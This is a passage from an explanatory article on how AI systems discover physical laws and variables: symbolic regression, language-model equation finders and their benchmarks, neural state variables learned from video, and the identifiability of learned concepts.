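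They then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at a given halo, using the properties of the halos around it. The data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos. After training, the network's messages appeared to contain only one informative number, and symbolic regression produced

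$$\hat\delta_i = a + \frac{S_i}{b + c\,M_i}, \quad\text{where}\quad S_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{d + M_j}{e + (f\,r_{ij})^{g}}$$

Here δ̂ᵢ is the predicted excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and the letters a to g are fitted constants. Sᵢ is a sum of the neighbors' masses that gives distant neighbors less weight.

The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a human-made formula that added up all the mass within a fixed radius. This comparison somewhat favors the machine's formula, because the researchers built the human-made one themselves from a standard intuition and gave it three fitted constants, compared with seven in the new one. In a second, more convincing test, they removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula, which had the same form. The network was more accurate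 on the remaining halos, with an error of 0.063 compared with the formula's 0.081, but on the excluded halos its error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

Every input to the formula is a quantity astronomers already use, and parts of it make physical sense, since nearer and heavier neighbors should count for more. Cranmer and colleagues found the other differences from the human-made version less clear and left them for later work. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Kyle Cranmer, a physicist and one of the paper's authors, said the equation describes the data very well, "but it's lacking the story about how you get there." Newton's laws came with such a story, because he could derive the planets' orbits from a force that also acts on falling objects. The dark matter formula is readable because its variables are familiar,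 but nobody has derived it from the physics of gravity, so it does not explain why it fits the data or show where it should stop working.

### Remembered laws and new ones

Since about 2024, many equation-discovery systems have used a language model to propose formulas and ordinary numerical software to fit the constants. The model has knowledge that evolutionary search lacks, so it can suggest an inverse-square law at once if the columns have names like "mass" and "distance." It may also recite a memorized answer. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of this on 100 textbook equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where a model's error dropped abruptly within the first few attempts instead of falling gradually.

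The LLM-SRBench benchmark is designed to keep language models from reciting equations they have memorized. In 111 problems, it rearranges a known equation to solve for a different variable, and in the other 128, it combines known terms with invented but plausible ones. In 2025, the best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the equations with invented terms, the best results ranged from about 10% in physics to 28% in materials science. Good predictions were much more common than correct equations. In materials science, one system's predictions met the benchmark's 10% error tolerance on 88% of the problems, but it found the right form for only 20%.

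Those tests used small models that are now old, and better software has since raised the scores. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model four roles, including proposing formulas and simplifying them. It solved 48% of the invented-term problems to within 1%, compared with 26% for an earlier method using the same small model. This score measures prediction, though, and doesn't show how many of the formulas had the right form.

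Language models also do better when combined with a conventional search. *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) compared evolutionary search, a language model alone and a combination of the two on 158 LLM-SRBench problems. The language model alone did not come first on any of them. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, favor having the model suggest variables, operators and how deep to search, and using numerical tests to determine which equations are kept. This also suits human oversight, because an equation that fails the tests is rejected however persuasively the model argues for it.

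Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate memory from discovery most clearly, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They took 118 problems from recent research and asked fourteen models to write down the published formula from a description of the variables, with no data. All fourteen could do so for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The researchers then changed each law by adding or altering terms and let the models query a simulator of the altered version. Models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time on the problems every model had remembered, and 61% of the time on those none had. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of cases, whether or not they had remembered the original. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all fourteen models found the textbook part but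 not the rest.

Memory, then, helps with the old part of a law and hardly at all with the new part. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of all cases and in 39% of those where no model had remembered the original, so the strongest models can find structure that they could not have recalled. But accuracy was a poor guide to quality. In a companion test on real data, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem and found that the one with the better fit also broke fewer scientific constraints 53.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

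In all these tests, someone has already chosen the variables. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) removes part of that help with a benchmark of 80 simulated worlds that have randomly generated equations. The discovery system is told what it can measure and adjust, but not how many hidden quantities lie behind the measurements or which measurements are only noise. It chooses experiments within a limited budget and submits a model. To pass, the model must predict experiments outside the range of the original ones, including new interventions and much longer runs.

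GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven language models solved between 17 and 24. The older methods did far worse, even though Ji and colleagues gave them up to three sets of data for each world and counted a success on any of them:

| Method | Worlds attempted | Solved | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy with polynomials | 32 | 0 | 14 |
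| Sparse regression with a richer library | 52 | 4 | 27 |
| Evolutionary search (PySR) | 44 | 7 | 21 |

The richer library contained the kinds of function used to build the worlds, so a poor choice of terms cannot fully explain the low scores. Hidden quantities, noise and unhelpful experiments also made the laws harder to find. For the language models, at least, the main difficulty was finding the form of the law. In 268 of their 490 failures, the correct equations would have passed if their unknown constants had been fitted to the data the model had already collected.

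A model could also find the right variables and still get the equations wrong. In a world with twelve interacting parts, GPT-6 Astra and a DeepSeek model both correctly identified which parts influenced which. But the DeepSeek model's equations had each influence growing in proportion to its cause, while the actual influences leveled off, and its error was ten times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. In another world, the same DeepSeek model revised its equations and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126 because the revision replaced a term that limited a population with one that let it grow indefinitely.

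Other benchmarks with altered physics give similar results. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest of eleven models passed only half of the benchmark's worlds and consistently failed those that required uncovering hidden structure. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), twelve models explored a simulated world with no assigned question, and only one discovered any of the altered laws.

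In their simulated worlds, Ji and colleagues guarantee that a correct model exists in the language they supply, with at most 16 constants. No one can guarantee that for a cell or a climate. Even with a shared language, the successful models seldom reproduced the hidden equations. Of the 230 models that passed every test, 224 used different terms from the true law, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities.

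## How machines build their own variables from raw data

A video has no labeled columns of data for an equation finder to use, so a machine that learns from video has to construct its own variables before it can look for a law. The best-known attempt is *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, a 2022 journal paper by Chen and colleagues at Columbia University.

### Counting the variables in a video

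The Columbia team used videos of nine systems. It simulated four of them: a circle moving around a ring, a spiral wave like those some chemical reactions produce, a single pendulum, and a double pendulum (one arm hanging from another) whose upper arm is a spring. It filmed three others: a rigid double pendulum, a desk toy made of two pivoting sticks, and an air dancer (a figure that flaps above a fan). The footage of the last two, a lava lamp and a fire, came from YouTube.

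A first network compresses two consecutive frames into a short code, here 64 numbers, and decodes it into a prediction of the next two frames. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between the prediction and the real frames. Because the decoder receives only this code, the code tends to keep what changes, such as the position of an arm. The decoder can memorize what stays the same, such as the wall behind the arm.

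Sixty-four numbers are still far more than are needed to describe a pendulum. Each moment of the video gives one point in a 64-dimensional space. For a single pendulum, these points lie on a curved surface, because the pendulum's angle and angular velocity completely determine its state. The dimension of that surface, here two, is the system's intrinsic dimension, which is also the number of state variables needed to describe the system.

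To estimate it, the team used a method that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, which relies on distances between neighboring points. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbors inside. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. If Tⱼ is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from k neighbors is

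$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The program then averages the logarithms of these ratios over many points. With more dimensions, more of the neighbors sit near the edge of the circle or sphere, so the ratios are closer to 1 and their logarithms are smaller. An average logarithm of 0.5 means two dimensions, and 0.25 means four.

Finally, a second network compresses the 64 numbers into the estimated number of variables and learns to reconstruct the original 64 from them. The team calls the compressed values neural state variables.

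| System | Footage | Estimated dimension | Known answer | Variables used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Simulated | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Spiral wave | Simulated | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | Simulated | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Real | 4.71 | 4 | 4 |
| Stick toy | Real | 4.89 | 4 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | Simulated | 5.34 | 6 | 6 |
| Air dancer | Real | 7.57 | None | 8 |
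| Lava lamp | Real | 7.89 | None | 8 |
| Fire | Real | 24.70 | None | 24 |

To get the numbers in the last column, the team rounded each estimate to an even number. This suits mechanics because every position comes with a velocity. Ordinary rounding would have wrongly given 5 for both double pendulums and the stick toy. Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, object that the even-number rule leaves room for confirmation bias. The rule also has no obvious justification for a flame.

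The network improves the count for the pendulums. Slides by co-author Huang, *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data* (2023), show that the same estimator gives 7.08 for the rigid double pendulum and 11.47 for the stick toy when applied directly to the images. The count also depends on the estimator. When Chen and colleagues applied four other estimators to the same network codes, they got values from 3.33 to 5.00 for the rigid double pendulum and from 2.66 to 6.33 for the circle. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that many estimators may not work well beyond the datasets they have been tested on.

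The three systems without a known answer show how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues, whose pendulum variable z₀ was described at the start, reran the 2022 method and applied their own system, the Temporally-Informed Dynamics Encoder (TIDE). In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried a newer type of network.

| System | 2022 estimate | 2022 method, rerun | TIDE | LyTimeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
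| Air dancer | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 | 8.05 |
| Lava lamp | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 | 7.99 |
| Fire | 24.70 | 10.39 | 8.01 | 24.32 |

Yu and colleagues call their figure for fire a near-perfect match, but they compared it with the 2022 values of 8, 8 and 24, which are estimates that they treat as the true answers. Hod Lipson co-authored all three studies, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories. Nobody yet knows how many variables a video of a fire requires.

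### What the neural state variables meant

Two of the four variables the program found for a rigid double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the team compared the other two with linear and angular velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and combinations of known quantities, but found no perfect match. "We don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking," said Boyuan Chen, who led the work. When the team restarted the program, it produced a different set of the same number of variables, so working out what one run's variables meant would not have explained the next run's.

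A less demanding test checked whether the variables together contained the standard quantities. For the elastic pendulum, the team fitted a regression from the six learned variables to the known ones. The average error was 7.9 degrees for the upper angle and 14.1 degrees for the lower one. Compressing the same code to six numbers using only weighted sums gave errors of 14.1 and 28.0 degrees. The learned variables therefore contained much of the physical information, though imprecisely. But the regression has to be trained on the true angles, and for a flame there is no agreed list of quantities to use instead.

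The variables were useful even without names. When the first network uses its own predictions as input, the video eventually blurs or falls apart, because small errors push the code toward values that match no possible picture. Four numbers leave less room for such errors. On the rigid double pendulum, predictions made through the four variables were more stable, and a mixed scheme that used the larger code for several steps and then passed through the four variables once was more accurate.

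### SciNet's answers to chosen questions

Physicists at ETH Zürich had already built SciNet, a network whose variables were easier to recognize (Iten, Metger et al., 2020, *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*). Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers. Its decoder takes those numbers and a question, such as where a particle will be at a given time, and produces an answer without access to the observations. The numbers therefore need to hold only the information required to answer the questions, not enough to reconstruct the observations.

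The physicists tried SciNet on four simulated problems. Given the positions of a damped pendulum over time, it stored the frequency in one number and the damping in another, and set the spare numbers to zero. For two colliding particles, it used the total angular momentum, which the collision conserves. For one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, the prediction error dropped once SciNet had two numbers, and for two qubits once it had six, as many as quantum theory requires. When the measurements were incomplete, the error stayed high however many numbers the network had. People can use such an error as a warning that the data are incomplete, without having to interpret the variables.

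In the fourth problem, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. It learned two numbers, each a weighted sum of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues compare this to Copernicus's conclusion that the planets circle the Sun.

The comparison overstates what the machine did. The physicists allowed the two numbers to change only by a constant amount at each step, and they simulated circular orbits. On a circular orbit, a planet's angle around the Sun grows by the same amount every week. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses direction, so its angle cannot follow that rule. A network that has to obey the rule will therefore be pushed toward the Sun-centered angles. Real orbits are ellipses, and Mars runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind a steady pace, so the restriction would fit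 real observations less well.

Iten and colleagues also rewarded SciNet for keeping its numbers statistically independent, and they varied the underlying parameters independently in the simulations. They write that what makes a good representation is "a choice we have to make," and that the textbook variables emerged on the assumption of uncorrelated samples. If heavily damped pendulums also tended to swing slowly, SciNet might fail to separate damping from frequency. The physicists recognized the variables by comparing them with quantities they already had in mind, and they expect it would still be hard to extract insight from an entirely new representation.

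### Smoother and more physical variables

Most later systems also require the learned variables to behave in some way like the ones physicists use. TIDE requires them to change smoothly. A pendulum's angle never jumps between frames, but the variables learned by the 2022 method often do, so Zhang and colleagues penalize sudden changes during training. On the single pendulum, their measure of roughness fell from 178 to 1.1. Formulas written in standard variables then fitted the learned variables with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.34 for the 2022 method. They obtained the formula for z₀ this way.

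Chavelli and colleagues build in more physics by requiring half of the variables to act as positions and the other half to be the rates at which those positions change. A second version starts with ten variables and pushes any that contribute little toward zero, so the researchers can count the remaining variables instead of estimating the number and rounding it. A third version also requires the variables to obey Hamilton's equations, the laws of motion for systems that conserve energy.

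The second and third versions found the known number of variables for all five systems tested. However, this result depends on a weight that sets how much accuracy matters relative to having few variables, and a higher weight tends to keep more variables. The researchers used a different weight for each system, from 7 for the spiral wave to 50 for the elastic pendulum in the second version. Anyone studying an unfamiliar system would have to choose the weight without knowing the correct number of variables. Pairing the variables also guarantees an even number of them, and conservation of energy is a poor assumption for anything with friction.

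The variables became easier to recognize. For the double pendulum, they tracked the horizontal positions of the two arms. For the single pendulum, one of them roughly tracked cos 2θ, where θ is the arm's angle. But cos 2θ and its rate of change are the same for a swing on the left and its mirror image on the right. A variable that matched cos 2θ exactly would not show which side the arm was on, so cos 2θ cannot be the variable's full meaning.

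Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, leave their variables unnamed and look for things scientists can do with them anyway. They make the variables V smooth and train another network, F, to give their rates of change:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = F(V)$$

Solving F(V) = 0 finds the states in which nothing moves. The decoder turns the solution into a picture. For a pendulum, the picture shows the arm hanging straight down, even if no training video contained that state. The behavior of F near that point gives the natural frequency, the rate of small swings. This rate doesn't depend on which variables describe the pendulum, so a person can use it without knowing what V stands for.

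The frequency estimates were 5% too low for the single pendulum, 7% and 15% too high for the double pendulum's two frequencies, and 19% too high for a weight on a spring. The largest error was for the simplest of these systems, which is a reason for caution about estimates for less familiar ones. The researchers also sorted 100 long recordings of the double pendulum into regular and chaotic motion by how quickly each one spread through the space of learned variables. They describe such results as suggestive until someone confirms them analytically. Another of their systems, a fluid flowing past a cylinder, needed three variables, which the 2022 rounding rule would have excluded because three is odd.

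By 2026, researchers were combining learned variables with the search for equations. The two tasks depend on each other, since good variables make the law simple and a simple law helps to identify good variables. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, use language-model agents to alternate between them. One agent extracts variables from the video, another fits an equation by sparse regression, a third tests the equation on later frames, and a fourth decides whether to revise the variables or the equation. When the variables come from an encoder, its next round of training minimizes

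$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\left\|\frac{dz}{dt} - f(z)\right\|^2$$

The first term measures how accurately the frames can be reconstructed from the variables z. The second measures how far z departs from the current equation f, and λ sets its weight. Without the first term, the encoder could satisfy a trivial equation by giving every frame the same value.

Li and colleagues report a 45% improvement over earlier methods in predicting beyond the data. How much people understand of the result depends on the tool the agent chose. Tracking moving objects gives variables that are ordinary positions in the picture, while using the encoder may give a short, readable law about quantities that nobody can name.

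*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes that no current approach fully solves the problem of finding variables, but that there is a feasible path to solving it. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that large general-purpose video models represent physical quantities in a distributed form, so they may not contain separate variables to extract.

### AI-Newton's written definitions

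AI-Newton (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at Peking University, stores every concept it invents as a written definition rather than inside a neural network. It starts with coordinates, time and three main kinds of object (balls, springs and inclined planes). Using algebra and differentiation, it can define new concepts from these, such as velocity as dx/dt for every ball. It defines a property of the object itself by a measuring procedure. For example, a ball's mass is the distance that a particular spring stretches when the ball hangs from it.

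When a quantity stays constant in one experiment, AI-Newton stores it as a concept and tries it in others. In this way it found that colliding balls conserve kinetic energy. The rule fails when a spring is involved, so the program searched for a simple extra term that would restore it and found elastic potential energy. It then added terms for gravity in the same way and reached the general law of energy conservation.

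On 46 simulated experiments, AI-Newton defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law up to a factor of two. It was not given the concepts of mass, force or energy, but people supplied the kinds of object, the coordinates, the permitted operations and a simulated world in which Newton's laws hold. Fang and colleagues' claim that it had no prior physical knowledge is therefore only partly fair. For a system without obvious objects, such as a lava lamp, someone would have to decide what the objects were before AI-Newton could describe it.

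AI-Newton can also discard a distinction a physicist would want to see. It sometimes defined mass twice, once by the stretch of a hanging spring (gravitational mass) and once by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates (inertial mass). It detected that the two always agree and kept only one, but that agreement was a starting point for Einstein's general theory of relativity.

### What people receive from each method

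| Method | What a person receives | What remains to be interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural state variables | An estimated count, that many numbers for each moment, and a network that predicts video from them | What the numbers stand for and whether the count is right |
| SciNet | A few numbers and a network that answers chosen questions | Which physical quantity, or mixture of quantities, each number represents |
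| TIDE | Smooth numbers, with formulas if standard variables exist | Why those mixtures matter, and everything about a system with no standard variables |
| Second-order and Hamiltonian constraints | Position-like numbers paired with their rates of change | What the "positions" are and whether the assumed physics holds |
| Smooth variables with a network for their rates of change | Resting states as pictures, frequencies, and signs of chaos | The law behind the behavior |
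| Pixel2Phys | An equation and the variables in it | The variables, if an encoder produced them |
| AI-Newton | Definitions, measuring procedures and laws | Which of about 90 concepts are worth keeping |

These outputs also differ in how easily other laboratories can measure them. A laboratory could measure AI-Newton's version of mass with the right spring and a ruler, but to measure a neural state variable it would need the trained network and probably a video shot from much the same angle. This is because the variable is defined only as what that network computes from the video's pixels.

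## Why accurate predictions do not settle which concepts are right

Chen and colleagues restarted their program on the same system and got a different set of neural state variables. Better training would not have determined which set was right, because if one set of variables predicts what a system will do, infinitely many other sets predict it just as well. More data of the same kind cannot determine this either.

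Suppose a system has a hidden state z that changes according to dz/dt = f(z), and instruments record g(z). Now choose any smooth, reversible function φ and describe the system by w = φ(z) instead. The chain rule of calculus gives the new law:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi'(z)\,f(z), \quad\text{where}\quad z = \varphi^{-1}(w)$$

The new model converts w back to z and applies g, so it predicts exactly the same recordings. A reversible change that leaves every prediction the same is called a reparametrization. *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots* (2026) gives a short proof for any number of hidden variables and notes that there are uncountably many valid alternatives.

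### Three laws for one population

Take bacteria growing in a flask that can feed only so many of them. Let x be the population as a share of that maximum. In the standard model, called logistic growth, the population grows almost exponentially at first and levels off as the flask fills. Biologists would write the law in x, but 1/x and the natural logarithm of x work too:

| Variable | Law | Value when the flask is a quarter full | Rate of change at that moment |
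|---|---|---|---|
| x | dx/dt = x − x² | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| u = 1/x | du/dt = 1 − u | 4 | −3 |
| w = ln x | dw/dt = 1 − eʷ | −1.386 | 0.75 |

The three rates describe the same growth. At x = 0.25, the slope of 1/x is −16, so the rate of change of u is −16 × 0.1875 = −3. The slope of ln x is 4, so the rate of change of w is 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75. One unit of time later, the laws give x = 0.475, u = 2.10 and w = −0.744, which all mean the flask is 47.5% full.

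The least familiar variable, u, has the simplest law. Its distance from 1 shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, as does the gap between hot coffee and room temperature. u is the number of times the present population would fit into the flask, which someone counting cells would be unlikely to record. An equation finder that penalizes length might well prefer u, because 1 − u has three nodes, counted as in symbolic regression, while 1 − eʷ has four and x − x·x has five.

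The equivalence has two practical limits. An empty flask has no value of 1/x or ln x, so only the first law covers it. Noise also affects the variables differently. Miscounting 0.05 as 0.06 changes u from 20 to 16.7, while miscounting 0.90 as 0.91 barely changes it. Two programs that fit the same noisy counts, one in x and one in u, could therefore produce slightly different models.

Some features are the same in every description. All three laws have a resting state when the flask is full (x = 1, u = 1, w = 0), and near that state the remaining gap closes at the same rate in all three. This is why Huang, Cho and Chen could estimate a pendulum's natural frequency from variables they left unnamed.

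### What makes a set of variables unique

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different data. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, so an observer cannot distinguish the two however many tosses they see. To the researchers, interpreting the quantities in such a model seems futile.

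Requiring the hidden variables to be statistically independent of one another is enough to identify them when the measurements are weighted sums of those variables and the variables do not follow bell curves. Researchers use this method to separate mixed signals. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is not enough when the measurements mix the variables in more complicated ways. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) explains, they showed how to take any two variables and construct a third that is independent of the first.

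Two different pairs of independent numbers can describe the same people's heights and weights. One pair keeps height and replaces weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The other keeps weight and replaces height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Each pair contains all the original information, so independence cannot show which pair is the real one. SciNet's training rewarded it for keeping its numbers independent, but for the same reason, independence alone cannot explain why it arrived at a pendulum's frequency and damping.

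Additional assumptions can restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that rely on patterns over time, or on an extra measured variable that affects how the hidden ones are distributed. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) replaces the extra variable with the assumption of a sparse relationship, roughly that each measurement depends on only a few hidden variables. According to the same paper, most results for complicated mixtures still allow any reversible change to each hidden variable separately. A method based on those results can separate the population of one flask from that of another, but cannot determine whether to represent a population as x, 1/x or ln x.

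Assumptions about noise can narrow the choice of variables further. Suppose random jolts of constant size hit the population x. In u, the same jolts are 16 times as large when the flask is a quarter full and 4 times as large when it is half full. Requiring jolts of constant size therefore rules out u. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for linear systems with several hidden variables. If researchers observe such a system under two suitably different levels of noise, the hidden variables are unique except for their order, scale and zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, differ only in scale and zero point.

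Experiments can also help identify a system's hidden variables. Without them, the best guarantee is often that the variables are unique up to an affine change, so the learned variables could be any reversible weighted mixture of the true ones, plus constants. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives this guarantee for systems that switch between several laws, but needs further assumptions to rule out mixtures. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) rules them out with interventions. If an experimenter can push each hidden variable separately, a mixture can be detected because it responds to more than one push. If the experimenter can only push variables in groups, the groups can be told apart, but not the variables within each group. A closed-loop system that chooses its own interventions can make better use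 of such results than a program that learns only from videos, provided that each intervention affects what people think it does.

Even when a method singles out one variable, it may not be one that scientists commonly use. If bacteria divide and die at random, for example, the random fluctuations in their population grow roughly with the square root of the population, at least while it is small. The square root of the population then has fluctuations of roughly constant size, so a method that relies on constant fluctuations would tend to select it over the population itself.

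### Do two AI scientists agree?

Classical mechanics can describe the same system in two equivalent ways, with a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian. For a simple system, the Hamiltonian is kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Each has a different procedure for deriving the motion. For a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity y and all constants set to 1, both procedures give an acceleration of −x.

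Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a neural network that learns both a function S of position and velocity and a formula that uses S to predict acceleration. The formula, learned by the final layer, is a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms. Four are position, velocity and the two first derivatives of S. The other 168 multiply one of those four by one or two matrices chosen from the second derivatives of S and their inverses. The researchers trained many copies of the network from different random starting points and treated each as a separate scientist.

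A single term is enough for the mass on a spring. The network predicted the motion accurately, but about 42 terms stayed significant, together making up 99% of the total weight, even though training favored small weights. These terms are mostly repetitions rather than 42 rival theories. If S contains only squares and products of x and y, its second derivatives are constants, so many of the terms are just multiples of x. Fu and colleagues found that the significant terms were strongly correlated and mainly represented one theory.

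They then required the networks to account for more systems with the same recipe, adding a pendulum, a planet under gravity and a spring obeying relativity. Some networks that had succeeded on the first spring failed on the pendulum, and others failed on later systems. In one network that succeeded on every system, the number of significant terms for the first spring fell from 20 to 6. The order of training also mattered, as networks that started with the harder systems relied more on velocity and on a derivative of S, and less on x.

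The networks also learned different descriptions depending on the systems they were trained on. Across 1,000 random starts, over 90% of the networks trained only on the spring and the pendulum learned a function resembling the Hamiltonian. With more complex systems, most learned one resembling the Lagrangian instead. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian accounted for 97% of the variation in the quantities the researchers compared, and the Hamiltonian for 73%.

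The researchers supplied positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian recipe, whereas the Hamiltonian recipe needs momentum. The result therefore does not show that machines left to themselves will find the Lagrangian. In relativity, momentum is not proportional to velocity, so the Hamiltonian could not fit well, and Fu and colleagues call the result "not extremely surprising" for this reason. This does not explain why the shift began with the planet, where momentum is proportional to velocity. Fu and colleagues suggest letting the networks learn their own coordinates as a next step.

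The researchers answer yes to the question in their paper's title, with caveats. Part of their evidence is that 50 networks trained on the same system had strongly correlated activity once each network's activity was reduced to its main component. For the simple systems, though, this component mostly tracked the true acceleration, which every accurate network has to predict, so some of the agreement only shows that the networks were all accurate.

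### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Kepler could predict the planets' paths very accurately, but it took Newton to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would also move from prediction to explanation. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet had not moved.

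The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. For comparison, they gave the same number of examples to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This method looked up the two most similar known cases and predicted the forces well.

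In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the force law that its predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Predictions | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
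| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five laws leave out distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the look-up method's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

The five formulas may not reflect five laws inside the network. If its predictions follow no short formula, the search may return a different bad fit for each sample. The comparison also favors the look-up method, which was given the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, yet the force depends on it. The researchers partly addressed this by supplying two force readings from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the implied law was still wrong (m₁/eʳ). In the test on our solar system, the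 network did badly even though they had scaled the forces so that the planet's mass did not matter.

Vafa and colleagues also wanted a test that did not depend on one chosen quantity such as force. When a learner has only a few examples, it has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume. A network that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics should assume patterns that depend on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the Newtonian state. Their inductive bias probe checks for this in three steps:

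1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the value to predict is a different simple function of the Newtonian state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, and have all the copies predict values for the same new orbits.
3. Compare the predictions. Orbits in similar states should get similar values from each copy, and orbits in different states should usually get different ones.

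The orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar values to orbits in very different states, and different values to orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers ran a simpler version on the board game Othello and on a walk along a line of five positions. In both, two situations either are in the same state or are not, so two scores are enough. One measures how often situations in the same state get the same prediction, and the other measures how often situations in different states get different predictions. The researchers scaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

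| Transformer trained on | Top prediction is a legal move | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, the network trained on millions of games had not learned to organize them by board position. It seems to have organized them partly by which moves were legal, since it was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63).

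The orbit version of the probe has a weakness that the Othello version avoids. It uses linear functions of the Newtonian state and measures how far apart the predictions are. A network that described orbits by some equivalent of u might not favor functions that are linear in x, and so get a low score only because it uses different variables. The larger force test is less vulnerable to this problem, because thousands of examples give a network a chance to learn a function that is awkward in its own variables.

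These results do not show that machines cannot find laws. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier graph network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built in. They also gave three language models from 2025 ten examples per solar system, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and the models mostly predicted the forces poorly. Much stronger models have since appeared, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of Ji and colleagues' simulated worlds by writing explicit equations.

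### Telling a relabeling from a shortcut

The two studies include two kinds of departure from the textbook. The many terms for the spring were mostly relabeling, since they expressed one theory in several equivalent forms. The networks that mastered the spring but failed at the pendulum had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well on the data at hand but fails when conditions change. The orbit network's failure on forces also looks more like a shortcut than a relabeling.

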